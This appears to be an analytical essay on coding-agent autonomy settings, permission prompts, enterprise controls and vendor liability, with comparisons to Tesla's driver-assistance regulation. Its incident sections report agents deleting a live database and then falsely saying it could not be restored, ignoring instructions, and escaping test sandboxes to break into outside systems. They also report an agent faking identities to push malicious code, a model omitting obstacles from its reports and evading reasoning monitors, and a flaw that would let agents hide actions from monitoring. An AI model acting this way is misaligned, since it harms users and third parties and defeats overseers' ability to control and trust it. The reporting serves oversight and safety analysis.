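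Tesla had a similar problem when it tried to collect feedback. In version 14 of FSD, drivers who took over from the car saw a menu that stayed on the screen until they picked a reason: parking, navigation, critical or other. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many annoyed owners pressed "Critical" every time, although that option was meant for serious problems. Tesla dropped the menu in version 15 in November 2026.

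Teslarati writes for Tesla enthusiasts and doesn't report how many owners did this, but the episode illustrates a problem with compulsory prompts that doesn't show up in approval rates. Each careless answer made a wrong turn look like a near-crash in the company's data. Salerno and colleagues' warning about products that learn from hurried approvals applies here.

### Ratings that reward monitoring

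The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, tried to give manufacturers a commercial reason to monitor drivers better by rating the safeguards in their driver-assistance systems. It had hoped to publish the ratings in 2022 but took until March 2024. IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

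IIHS gives a good rating only to systems that monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position, and that give visual and audible warnings when attention drifts. The alerts must escalate, and the car must follow an emergency procedure if the driver doesn't respond. IIHS calls partial automation a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer.

The products' names don't reliably indicate how well the systems monitor drivers. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists Lexus's Teammate as the only acceptable system. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems were rated poor, but so was Genesis's Highway Driving Assist 2, despite its modest name. GM's Super Cruise is also hands-free and was rated marginal, so letting drivers take their hands off the wheel doesn't by itself put a system at the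 bottom.

The ratings assess the systems' design, not crash outcomes. According to Autobody News, each rating applies only to the model tested, even if the manufacturer uses the same system name on other cars. The ratings are also a poor guide to Tesla's current monitoring, because the company has changed it repeatedly. Still, 11 of the 14 systems were rated poor, which suggests that competition had not produced strong safeguards by 2024. This result doesn't show whether buyers disliked monitoring or couldn't tell good monitoring from bad.

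Ratings address the second problem by giving buyers something to compare. IIHS also noted that Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, planned to give cars points for partial automation only if they monitored the driver adequately. Reviewers of coding agents could likewise credit a long unattended run only if the agent also did well on a test, such as HiL-Bench, of whether it asks useful questions.

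### Rules on names

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses manufacturers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla over its marketing. From May 2021, Tesla's website had described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025. The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Electrek (2026) quotes the ruling as placing Tesla in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

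The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that it would keep its licences. The threat to its sales in one state led Tesla to change its wording within two months, though this was more than two years after the DMV filed its accusations.

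Tesla went to court that same month to win back the names. It argued in a filing, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. If so, the drivers in NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes had seen those statements, which evidently didn't keep many of them watching the road. That doesn't prove that the name made them inattentive, since a car that drives smoothly for months could do so under any name. NHTSA claims only that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system too much.

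The ruling's effect on the product was less clear than its effect on the wording. The DMV had ordered Tesla to change Autopilot's name. In January 2026, before the deadline, Tesla instead ended Autopilot in the United States, which Electrek calls a "convenient FSD pivot". Tesla could then steer customers toward FSD, a more capable product with a bolder name and a monthly fee.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla also renamed the system in Europe. It became Tesla Assisted Driving in October, after Germany called the old name misleading. In the United States, Tesla still calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

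Advertisements can also imply more than a name does. Musk promotes FSD as a safer way for older people to get around. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts an advertisement featuring a 93-year-old with the fine print, which requires her, like any other driver, to watch the road. The people who would benefit most may be the least able to supervise the car. Coding agents create a similar mismatch when they let people who can't read code build software they can't properly review.

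Private lawsuits have so far put less pressure on Tesla's marketing than regulators have. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of California buyers could not sue as a class over Tesla's claims that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before buying. The court didn't decide whether the claims were false, and the case continues. But if buyers must sue one at a time, Tesla may pay very little for a misleading claim that costs each of them a modest sum.

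Microsoft's Autopilot mode in VS Code runs without interrupting the user, so the name suits it better than it suited Tesla's cars. The name could still mislead a developer who takes it to mean that the agent will make good decisions.

### How far the comparison goes

Regulators could act on driver assistance because they could count crashes. Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and cars record what the driver and the system were doing. Even so, the data Tesla receives remotely mainly covers crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA notes that only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag, so a manufacturer's own data can miss many less serious crashes.

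Coding agents leave detailed logs too, but their mistakes are mostly private. If Claude chooses the wrong way to store login sessions, the evidence is in one company's records, and that company may prefer to fix the problem quietly, so researchers would struggle to collect anything like NHTSA's 956 cases.

Two Tesla crashes from 2026 show why independent access to records matters. In June, a Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver, who had blamed Autopilot, told the authorities he had passed out. According to Teslarati's *Tesla has to fix a big problem with its old headlights* (2026), federal investigators found that he had engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going over 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

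In October, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators hadn't confirmed this from the car's data when Digital Trends described the crash, and the Katy case is a good reason to wait for that confirmation. A developer who blames an agent for deleting a database may also be mistaken about what they approved.

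Harm to strangers also makes regulation of cars easier to justify. Neither the woman in Katy nor the officers in Fairfield had chosen to use driver assistance. Many agent errors affect only the user, who can often undo them, so rules as strict as those for cars would be excessive for most coding work. Agents are more like cars when they can change a live system that other people depend on, as in the session migration.

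In most of the frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was in plain view, so the supervising driver needed only to look. A developer can't spot the hazard in the session migration just by reading the prompt, because it doesn't show the live database's address. Monitoring the user's attention can therefore help in a car and still accomplish little at a permission prompt.

A developer has more time to respond than a driver, however. A driver may have five seconds to notice a stopped truck, and handing back control at the last moment can itself be dangerous. An agent can usually stop before a risky step and wait safely for hours. Carmakers need to remind drivers frequently because they can't know which second will matter, but a coding agent can often recognise the consequential step in advance.

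## Do costly failures push vendors back toward caution?

People often complain in public when an agent destroys their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports about file damage, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involve confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate how an attack could succeed, and 83 describe flaws without showing that they hurt anyone.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces most reports to more than one cause. The model made a mistake in 168 reports, for instance by deleting files the user wanted to archive. The harness provided too little protection in 218. User review contributed to 105, including 80 in which users had auto-approved the action. When reports of harm or attack made the outcome clear, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

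We can't tell from these figures how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many accidents people didn't report. We can't use them to rank products either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but 205 of the 290 reports came from GitHub's issue pages, which favours products whose users report bugs there.

The reports also don't show how much riskier auto-approval is, because they don't show what share of all sessions used it. The 80 auto-approved cases make up 28% of the total. If 28% of all sessions ran with auto-approval, those sessions would be no more likely than others to produce a report. If only 10% did, they would be about 3.4 times as likely. People who had switched off their prompts may also be more embarrassed to report an accident.

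Individual cases are better evidence of how vendors respond. The table includes both accidents with released products and incidents in companies' own tests.

| Incident | Setting | What failed | Who bore the loss | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Customer product | The agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | SaaStr, a customer, which recovered the data | Separate test and live databases, easier restoration, a planning-only mode |
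| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Open-source product | The agent deleted email despite an instruction to wait | Summer Yue, its user | Debate at an industry conference |
| Australian government systems, June 2026 | Research task | An OpenAI agent got into four systems | The Australian government | Official criticism of OpenAI's late report |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's internal tests | Agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems | Hugging Face, four other services and OpenAI | Paused training, stronger isolation, more monitoring |
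| Research model, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal work | The model gained limited internet access | OpenAI, which says it contained the incident | Another pause, then training without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal tests | The model did not stay within its tasks | OpenAI, which gave up an October launch | A cancelled release, then GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

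### Instructions that didn't hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies. He had ordered a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters, and it deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

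Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) reports that he announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for undoing changes, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it touch their code. SaaStr says the announcement came within 72 hours.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's workspace connects to the development database, and for most apps the agent can read live data only through a copy it cannot change. With this separation, the session migration from the login example would run on test data by default, which would protect the live database even if the developer approved every prompt without reading it.

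Lemkin still didn't get the code freeze he had asked for. SaaStr pointed out that the planning mode would let him discuss ideas safely but wouldn't truly enforce a freeze. Replit had reduced the damage its agent could do but hadn't ensured that the agent would stop when told.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected her main inbox, the agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails.

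Yue said the agent lost her instruction when the larger inbox forced it to compress its history, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. Speakers at Mobile World Congress, a large technology conference, debated the episode on the main stage the following week, according to Fortune (2026).

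Both failures are common in the 290 reports. Models didn't follow the user's instructions in 56 reports. In 38 the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 it lost one, usually because a long session outgrew its memory. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context. A database that the agent can't write to remains protected however long the session runs. Yan draws the same distinction from Yue's case.

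### Failures in companies' own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models when agents broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had set up the test, and no customer had switched off a permission prompt, so it couldn't blame a user's settings for the attack.

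OpenAI had made only a limited repair after an earlier incident. By 4 July, the agents' activity had caused an outage in one of its internal systems. According to OpenAI, its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, and the evaluations then resumed. The attack on Hugging Face came later that month.

OpenAI pulled back much further after the attack. It immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

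OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. But work on customer-facing products continued, so the pause delayed future models more than it restricted the agents customers already used.

When work resumed, OpenAI had isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network access and expanded monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, a research model still exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Training resumed less than a month later, on 1 October, with internet access barred.

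The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the well-known cases are probably a small sample.

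Anthropic's agents have overstepped in tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity trials with agents from both companies, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took real actions the researchers hadn't authorised. In the most serious cases, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI found that some tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as configured, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*.

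The Australian incident also began with an obstacle, when an OpenAI agent researching government healthcare spending in June had trouble finding information. It logged into a Medicare statistics service, which held aggregated figures rather than individual claims, and then gained access to three more government systems. OpenAI took almost three months to report the incident.

In these cases, the agents should have stopped and reported that they couldn't continue. Benchmarks that give no credit for stopping could encourage agents to look for workarounds instead, although the incidents don't show that training caused the behaviour. The lawyer Everett Lupton argued that agents make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to follow every action, and recommended access limits, detailed logs and automatic shutdown.

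### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a vendor will give up a product out of caution. The model had promised major improvements, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it didn't meet the company's requirements for respecting task boundaries, getting authorisation and communicating with the user.

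A costly failure may have contributed indirectly to that decision. OpenAI found the problems in its own tests, before any customer used the model. But it did so after the Hugging Face attack and two pauses, when another incident would have been especially damaging. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released the model despite the same test results.

OpenAI quickly filled the gap in its product line, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the press reported the cancellation. OpenAI claims the model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

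Seven weeks might have been enough to fix the behaviour, but OpenAI's safety report on the new model is mixed. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the report's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work. GPT-6 Astra is the model customers already had, so the finding doesn't show how much the new model improved on the one OpenAI shelved.

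GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This is a serious weakness in a background agent because the developer may read only its final report. In the login example, the agent might not mention that it had found two ways of storing sessions and guessed which to keep. In some tests, the new model was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning, which could weaken one of the safeguards OpenAI has been expanding.

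### Why failures haven't brought back prompts

Vendors have mostly responded to these failures by limiting what agents can reach, watching them more closely and making damage easier to undo. They haven't restored routine permission prompts. On 7 August, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. On 20 August, two days after news of its training pause, OpenAI retired the Codex policy that prompted users most often.

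The decisions are compatible, though their timing looks odd. People catch few dangerous commands at permission prompts, so a vendor that takes accidents seriously has good reason to invest in other safeguards. Anthropic's August announcement describes several additions to auto mode. The classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. It also checks for unsaved work before Claude runs a command that could discard it. In one internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode caught Claude trying to assign a role with full administrative control.

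Isolation and recovery tools are also cheaper for users than approval prompts. Suppose an agent runs 20 database commands per session, and one session in 10,000 destroys live data worth $50,000. The expected loss is $5 per session. If each prompt takes $2 of the developer's time, a prompt before every command would cost $40 per session and save at most $5. A restore button that limited the damage to $500 would cut the expected loss to five cents.

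That advantage disappears when an action can't be undone, such as leaking a secret. Secrets leaked in 17% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks in the 290-report study. YoloFS, a file system built by the study's researchers, holds file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, but asks before the agent reads something sensitive.

Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks. The changes in the other three stayed in a temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed less user input. But YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, so it couldn't restore a remote database of login sessions.

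Users may also switch off a safeguard that gets in their way. In 41 of the reports, sandboxes blocked legitimate commands or left important files exposed. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Some responses give people a larger role. Replit's planning mode lets the user discuss a change before the agent can make it, and OpenAI treated seeking authorisation as a condition for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Vendors seem willing to involve people in deciding what the agent should do and is allowed to do, while continuing to remove prompts for routine commands.

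### Did customers leave?

Lemkin initially wrote that he would "never trust @Replit again", and Masad promised him a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Within days, SFist (2025) reported that he was still using Replit after what he called "mega improvements". He went on to build more than ten apps with agents like Replit's, and people have used those apps over 750,000 times, according to SaaStr. Many Replit executives attended his 2026 conference.

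Lemkin's return is weak evidence of how other customers would react, because his situation was unusual. His public complaint got the chief executive's attention, he recovered his data, and he runs a business that software vendors want to be part of. A customer with no audience and no backup might have cancelled quietly. Still, a customer may stay even after suffering a widely publicised failure if the vendor repairs the product quickly.

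Replit began advertising Agent 3's 200-minute runs about two months after the deletion, so its advertising did not become more modest. In the meantime, it had started to separate its databases, which it called essential for trust and safer experimentation, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Better isolation can make an agent safer, but it also gives the vendor a reason to let the agent run longer.

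Cancellations would show how customers reacted to an accident better than total sales, which can grow even as customers leave. If an accident drives away 1,000 customers in a month when 5,000 new ones join, the vendor still gains 4,000 customers overall. A study could compare cancellations before and after the accident with those at a similar vendor that had no accident, and separate customers who knew about the accident from those who didn't.

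## How do company administrators use autonomy settings?

When an agent does damage at work, the employer usually bears much of the cost, so it has a reason to limit what developers can switch off. But the employer also pays for the time developers spend on permission prompts. If each of 550 employees spent five minutes a day answering them, the company would lose about 46 hours of work a day. An administrator may therefore want to remove some prompts and require others.

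### What an administrator can fix

In Claude Code, administrators use managed settings, which override nearly everything a developer or project configures. Claude Code can fetch them from Anthropic's servers and check for changes every hour, or the company can install them on each machine. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation from late 2026.

| Setting | What the administrator can do | What a developer can still do |
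|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Choose the mode for new sessions | Switch to any mode the company hasn't banned |
| Bypass mode | Ban it | Use auto mode, or write broad allow rules |
| Auto mode | Ban it | Use manual mode or, unless the company bans it too, bypass mode |
| Commands | Allow them, deny them or require a prompt | Add allow rules, unless the administrator locks the list |
| Sandbox | Turn it on and list approved internet addresses | Add addresses, unless the administrator locks the list |
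| Outside tools | List the ones Claude may connect to | Add tools, unless the administrator locks the list |
| Logging | Record sessions, tool use and tokens | Use another agent that the company doesn't log |

Developers can add to a managed list but can't remove anything from it, so a company could ban bypass mode and still have developers who let Claude run any Python program in manual mode. An administrator can prevent this by locking the permission rules. Claude Code then ignores the developers' own rules, including any extra restrictions they wrote, so Anthropic advises administrators to copy the restrictions they rely on into the managed settings.

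Protecting the live database from the session migration takes at least three settings. The administrator turns on the sandbox with a list of allowed addresses that omits the database, then locks the list so that a developer can't add the database. The third setting stops Claude Code from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Without this setting, an allow rule or bypass mode could approve the retry without a prompt, according to Anthropic.

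Blocking a single tool may achieve little. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* warns that if an administrator denies Claude's web-fetching tool but allows shell commands, Claude can still reach any website with `curl`, a common command-line program. Banning auto mode but leaving bypass mode available can even backfire, because developers who are tired of prompts may choose bypass mode, which has the fewest checks.

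Some sessions can run without the company's policy. A developer with administrator rights on their own machine can edit the managed settings there. Cowork, a part of Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, never fetches the settings an administrator enters in the online console. If the operating system blocks Claude Code from reading the managed settings file, sessions can start without its restrictions. Anthropic has made some other errors safer. For example, if an administrator enters an invalid value for the auto mode ban, Claude Code bans auto mode anyway.

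The available controls also depend on the type of account. Companies that use Claude Code through Anthropic's pay-as-you-go Console have no built-in screen for banning bypass mode or auto mode, according to Anthropic. They can still distribute a settings file themselves.

Other coding agents have similar controls. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* produces policy files for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The Codex file, `requirements.toml`, covers permissions, sandboxing and network access. PromptArmor also offers to design these policies for companies. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a policy file that users of the company's CoCo agent can't modify. The setting that forces CoCo to use a sandbox works only in the command-line version, so it doesn't protect people who use the desktop app.

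### How long did the Enterprise exception last?

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, an administrator had to approve it before developers on a Team plan could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In August, Anthropic made it the default on that plan but left it opt-in for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. Administrators who already wanted auto mode could make it the default through managed settings.

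Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise the following month and has since done so. If Morph's date of 28 September is right, the Enterprise exception lasted about six weeks. The HIPAA configuration keeps manual mode as the starting mode, but Anthropic still leaves auto mode and bypass mode available to developers.

Administrators must now act to prevent auto mode, whereas under the March rule they had to act to get it. Suppose 25 of 100 administrators want auto mode, 25 oppose it and 50 never look at the setting. With the same opinions, 25 companies would use auto mode under the March rule and 75 would under the current default.

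Even administrators who reviewed the change may have missed that auto mode discourages clarifying questions. Anthropic's August announcement describes extensive tests on dangerous commands but doesn't mention this effect. Anthropic discloses it in the documentation for permission modes.

Later updates can also change what a policy does. Since 9 November, Claude Code has turned on mods (add-ons that change how it works) that Claude wrote without prompting the user in auto mode and bypass mode. According to Anthropic, this happens even if the administrator has forbidden commands outside the sandbox, though deny rules and company policy still limit the actions a mod takes. A company can hold back updates by capping the version its developers run, but it then misses improvements to the classifier.

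### Three companies that adopted auto mode

Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health use auto mode widely, but they adopted it for different reasons. Their accounts come from Anthropic's customer stories, which promote the feature and leave out companies that rejected it.

Engineers at Nuro hated answering prompts, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow, for security and legal reasons. Kai Zhou's approval tool was meant to satisfy both sides by having a small model approve the 90% of actions that were routine. He shelved it when auto mode arrived. Vorwerck doesn't say whether Nuro had blocked bypass mode or only told engineers not to use it.

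Nuro's engineers also use their own settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Locking the company's permission rules could accidentally weaken this protection, because Claude Code would stop enforcing the engineers' restrictions unless Nuro had first copied them into the locked rules.

According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing engineers toward bypassing permission checks altogether. For those engineers, auto mode adds a safeguard. Gusto also routes Claude's connections to outside tools through its own system, which limits what Claude can do and inspects its prompts, so the company doesn't depend on auto mode's classifier alone.

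Gusto counted at least one classifier block in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. False alarms alone could produce that figure, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". In Anthropic's March test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 25 ordinary actions and no dangerous ones has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto engineer Chad Kunsman says the blocks he saw made sense, but Gusto would need to check a sample of the blocked actions to judge the classifier properly.

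Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. It had previously relied on hand-written lists of approved commands, which often rejected commands that chained several programs together. Employees in every department use Claude Code, and Garner has connected it to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, where companies keep sales records, customer support requests and other data. Many of these employees are probably less able than a developer to judge whether a shell command is safe, so they may lose little protection when a classifier replaces their permission prompts.

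At Garner, the rule that stops auto mode from approving messages to customers may not cover the whole company. Vorwerck presents it as an adjustment by Evan Magnussen, the platform engineering manager, who explains it as a personal preference. A managed rule would be safer for customers because it wouldn't depend on each employee making the same choice.

Garner's standard procedure for software work tells the agent to research a task and challenge its own assumptions, and to stop to ask a person only when it needs context it can't find. In the login example, the agent could investigate both ways of storing sessions by itself but would still ask which one to keep. Vorwerck doesn't report how often agents at Garner ask. Magnussen credits the standard procedure and the company's usage logs for his confidence in the rollout. He says it would be "very dangerous" to let employees build their own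 workflows without logs.

### Approval on shared scientific computers

Researchers who run shared computing systems have kept more approval steps. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe a website they built where scientists use coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to write and run large computations. Each agent works under the scientist's own identity and has no access that the scientist lacks.

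The system, called PegasusAI Studio, applies different rules to different actions:

- Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking.
- They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter their own permissions.
- They must ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands.

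The last rule protects other people as well as the user, since a mistaken submission could occupy computers that other scientists need.

Asking for approval at submission also lets the user approve many jobs at once. In one case, an agent diagnosed two failed attempts to reconstruct images of a black hole. With the user's approval, it rebuilt the missing software and submitted the computation again. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. If the agent had needed approval for each job, the scientist would have faced 55 prompts for one decision.

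Thareja and colleagues haven't let agents submit work unattended, because they first want evidence that agents can do it reliably without human correction. After each failed run, Studio records whether the user asked an agent for help and whether the next attempt succeeded, then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The researchers had no answers to analyse when they wrote the paper.

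Even with those answers, the researchers would know more about the quality of the repairs than about the value of approval. An agent that fixes 95% of failures may still need supervision if scientists routinely stop it from wasting thousands of hours of computer time. To assess the value of approval, the researchers would also need to record which submissions scientists refused and why.

### Restrictions that developers can avoid

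These cases don't show how common restrictions are, but Anthropic's June figures give a loose upper limit. Because 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, at most 75% could have been under an effective ban. The real share could be much lower, since many people who are free to use bypass mode don't, and the figures also appear to include people whose settings aren't controlled by an employer.

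A company can restrict only the tools it manages. Anthropic points out that Claude Code's managed settings have no effect on other agents, so a developer who dislikes the company's rules could use another product with a personal account, perhaps without telling anyone. Anthropic recommends that companies needing detailed audit logs send Claude Code's traffic through a gateway, which can record each request and who made it. But the gateway records nothing about agents that don't use it.

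This can make a ban look more successful than it is. Suppose a company records 1,000 agent sessions a week, 250 of them in bypass mode. After it bans bypass mode, it records 850 sessions, all with some form of check. Developers may have done the work from the missing 150 sessions by hand or moved it to an agent the company can't monitor. Gusto's approach carries less risk of this, because auto mode gave engineers much of the speed they wanted in a tool the company could still control.

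## Do liability and insurance restrain unsupervised agents?

Administrators restrict agents mainly to protect their own company. Liability law and insurance could also make vendors more careful by making them pay for more of the damage their agents cause. In the earlier example, a vendor asked for approval too rarely when it bore 5% of its users' losses but as often as users wanted when it bore 10%, so even a small change in who pays could matter.

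Suppose an agent with approval switched off runs the session migration and destroys a company's live customer database, and the backups are incomplete. The company has 20 developers and pays the agent's vendor $100 a month for each, or $24,000 a year. The incident costs the company $300,000 in lost sales and the cost of rebuilding its records. Businesses that use its application lose $150,000, and private users lose stored files worth $50,000.

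The developer who started the agent will probably pay nothing, because employers generally have to compensate outsiders for their employees' mistakes at work. A freelancer has no employer to pay that compensation.

### What the vendor owes its customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and require it to decide where human review is appropriate. Anthropic limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees, so the customer could recover at most $24,000, or 4.8% of the $500,000 total. It might well recover nothing, because the terms also exclude liability for lost data, revenue and business.

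Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make individual users responsible for "all Actions", which include anything Claude does to software on their behalf. The terms cap Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a freelancer who paid $20 a month could claim no more than $120.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require users of its agentic features to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. A developer who was asleep when an agent deleted a database would struggle to show that they had provided such oversight, although reading the results the next morning might be enough for a harmless task. It is unclear whether the clause covers Codex, because the section on Codex deals only with software licences.

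Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which govern Cursor unless a company has its own agreement, are the most explicit about auto-approval. Anyone who enables automatic execution assumes "all risks", including outages and data loss, and must arrange their own safeguards, testing and monitoring. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks legal terms, dates this version to January 2026. A broader clause, which makes users bear all the risks of the AI's suggestions, dates to June 2025, according to Schneider (2025) in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*.

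The table also includes OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, which the company may since have changed.

| Terms | Who answers for the agent's actions | Most the vendor will pay | Lost data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | The customer, for all activity under its account | 12 months' fees | Excluded |
| Anthropic, individual | The user, for "all Actions" | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Excluded, like all other damages |
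| OpenAI, business | The customer, for all activity under its account | 12 months' payments, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Not named, but most indirect losses excluded |
| OpenAI, individual | The user, at least for agentic features | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Excluded |
| Anysphere, standard | The user, who assumes "all risks" of automatic execution | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user's risk |

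These limits apply only as far as the law allows, so a court might set some of them aside.

Approving every command by hand barely improves a customer's legal position. A Cursor user who does so still accepts the agent's code at their own risk and under the same liability cap. The terms therefore give users a strong reason to be careful and vendors little reason to make supervision work well.

Customers have even less protection when they use beta or preview features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for these features to 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less. Auto mode launched as a research preview, so under these terms a customer paying $24,000 a year could have recovered at most $1,000 for an accident that auto mode caused. OpenAI's business agreement rules out any liability for beta services, and ConductAtlas still recorded that clause in August 2026.

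Vendors could use contracts to reward cautious customers. OpenAI already does this for intellectual property. It promises to cover certain claims that its output infringes someone's rights, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes a similar promise to cover damage an agent causes by accident.

The company's hosting provider is unlikely to accept liability either. Vercel, which hosts web applications, has changed its terms to clarify who is responsible when an AI tool acts on a customer's account, according to its *Updates to legal terms*. The change covers Vercel's own tools and those that customers connect.

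### Claims from people who never accepted the terms

The businesses and private users who lost data have no contract with the agent's vendor, so the vendor's liability cap doesn't bind them. They would probably claim against the company first, though its own terms may contain a similar cap. If 1,000 private users each lost $50, few would find it worth suing.

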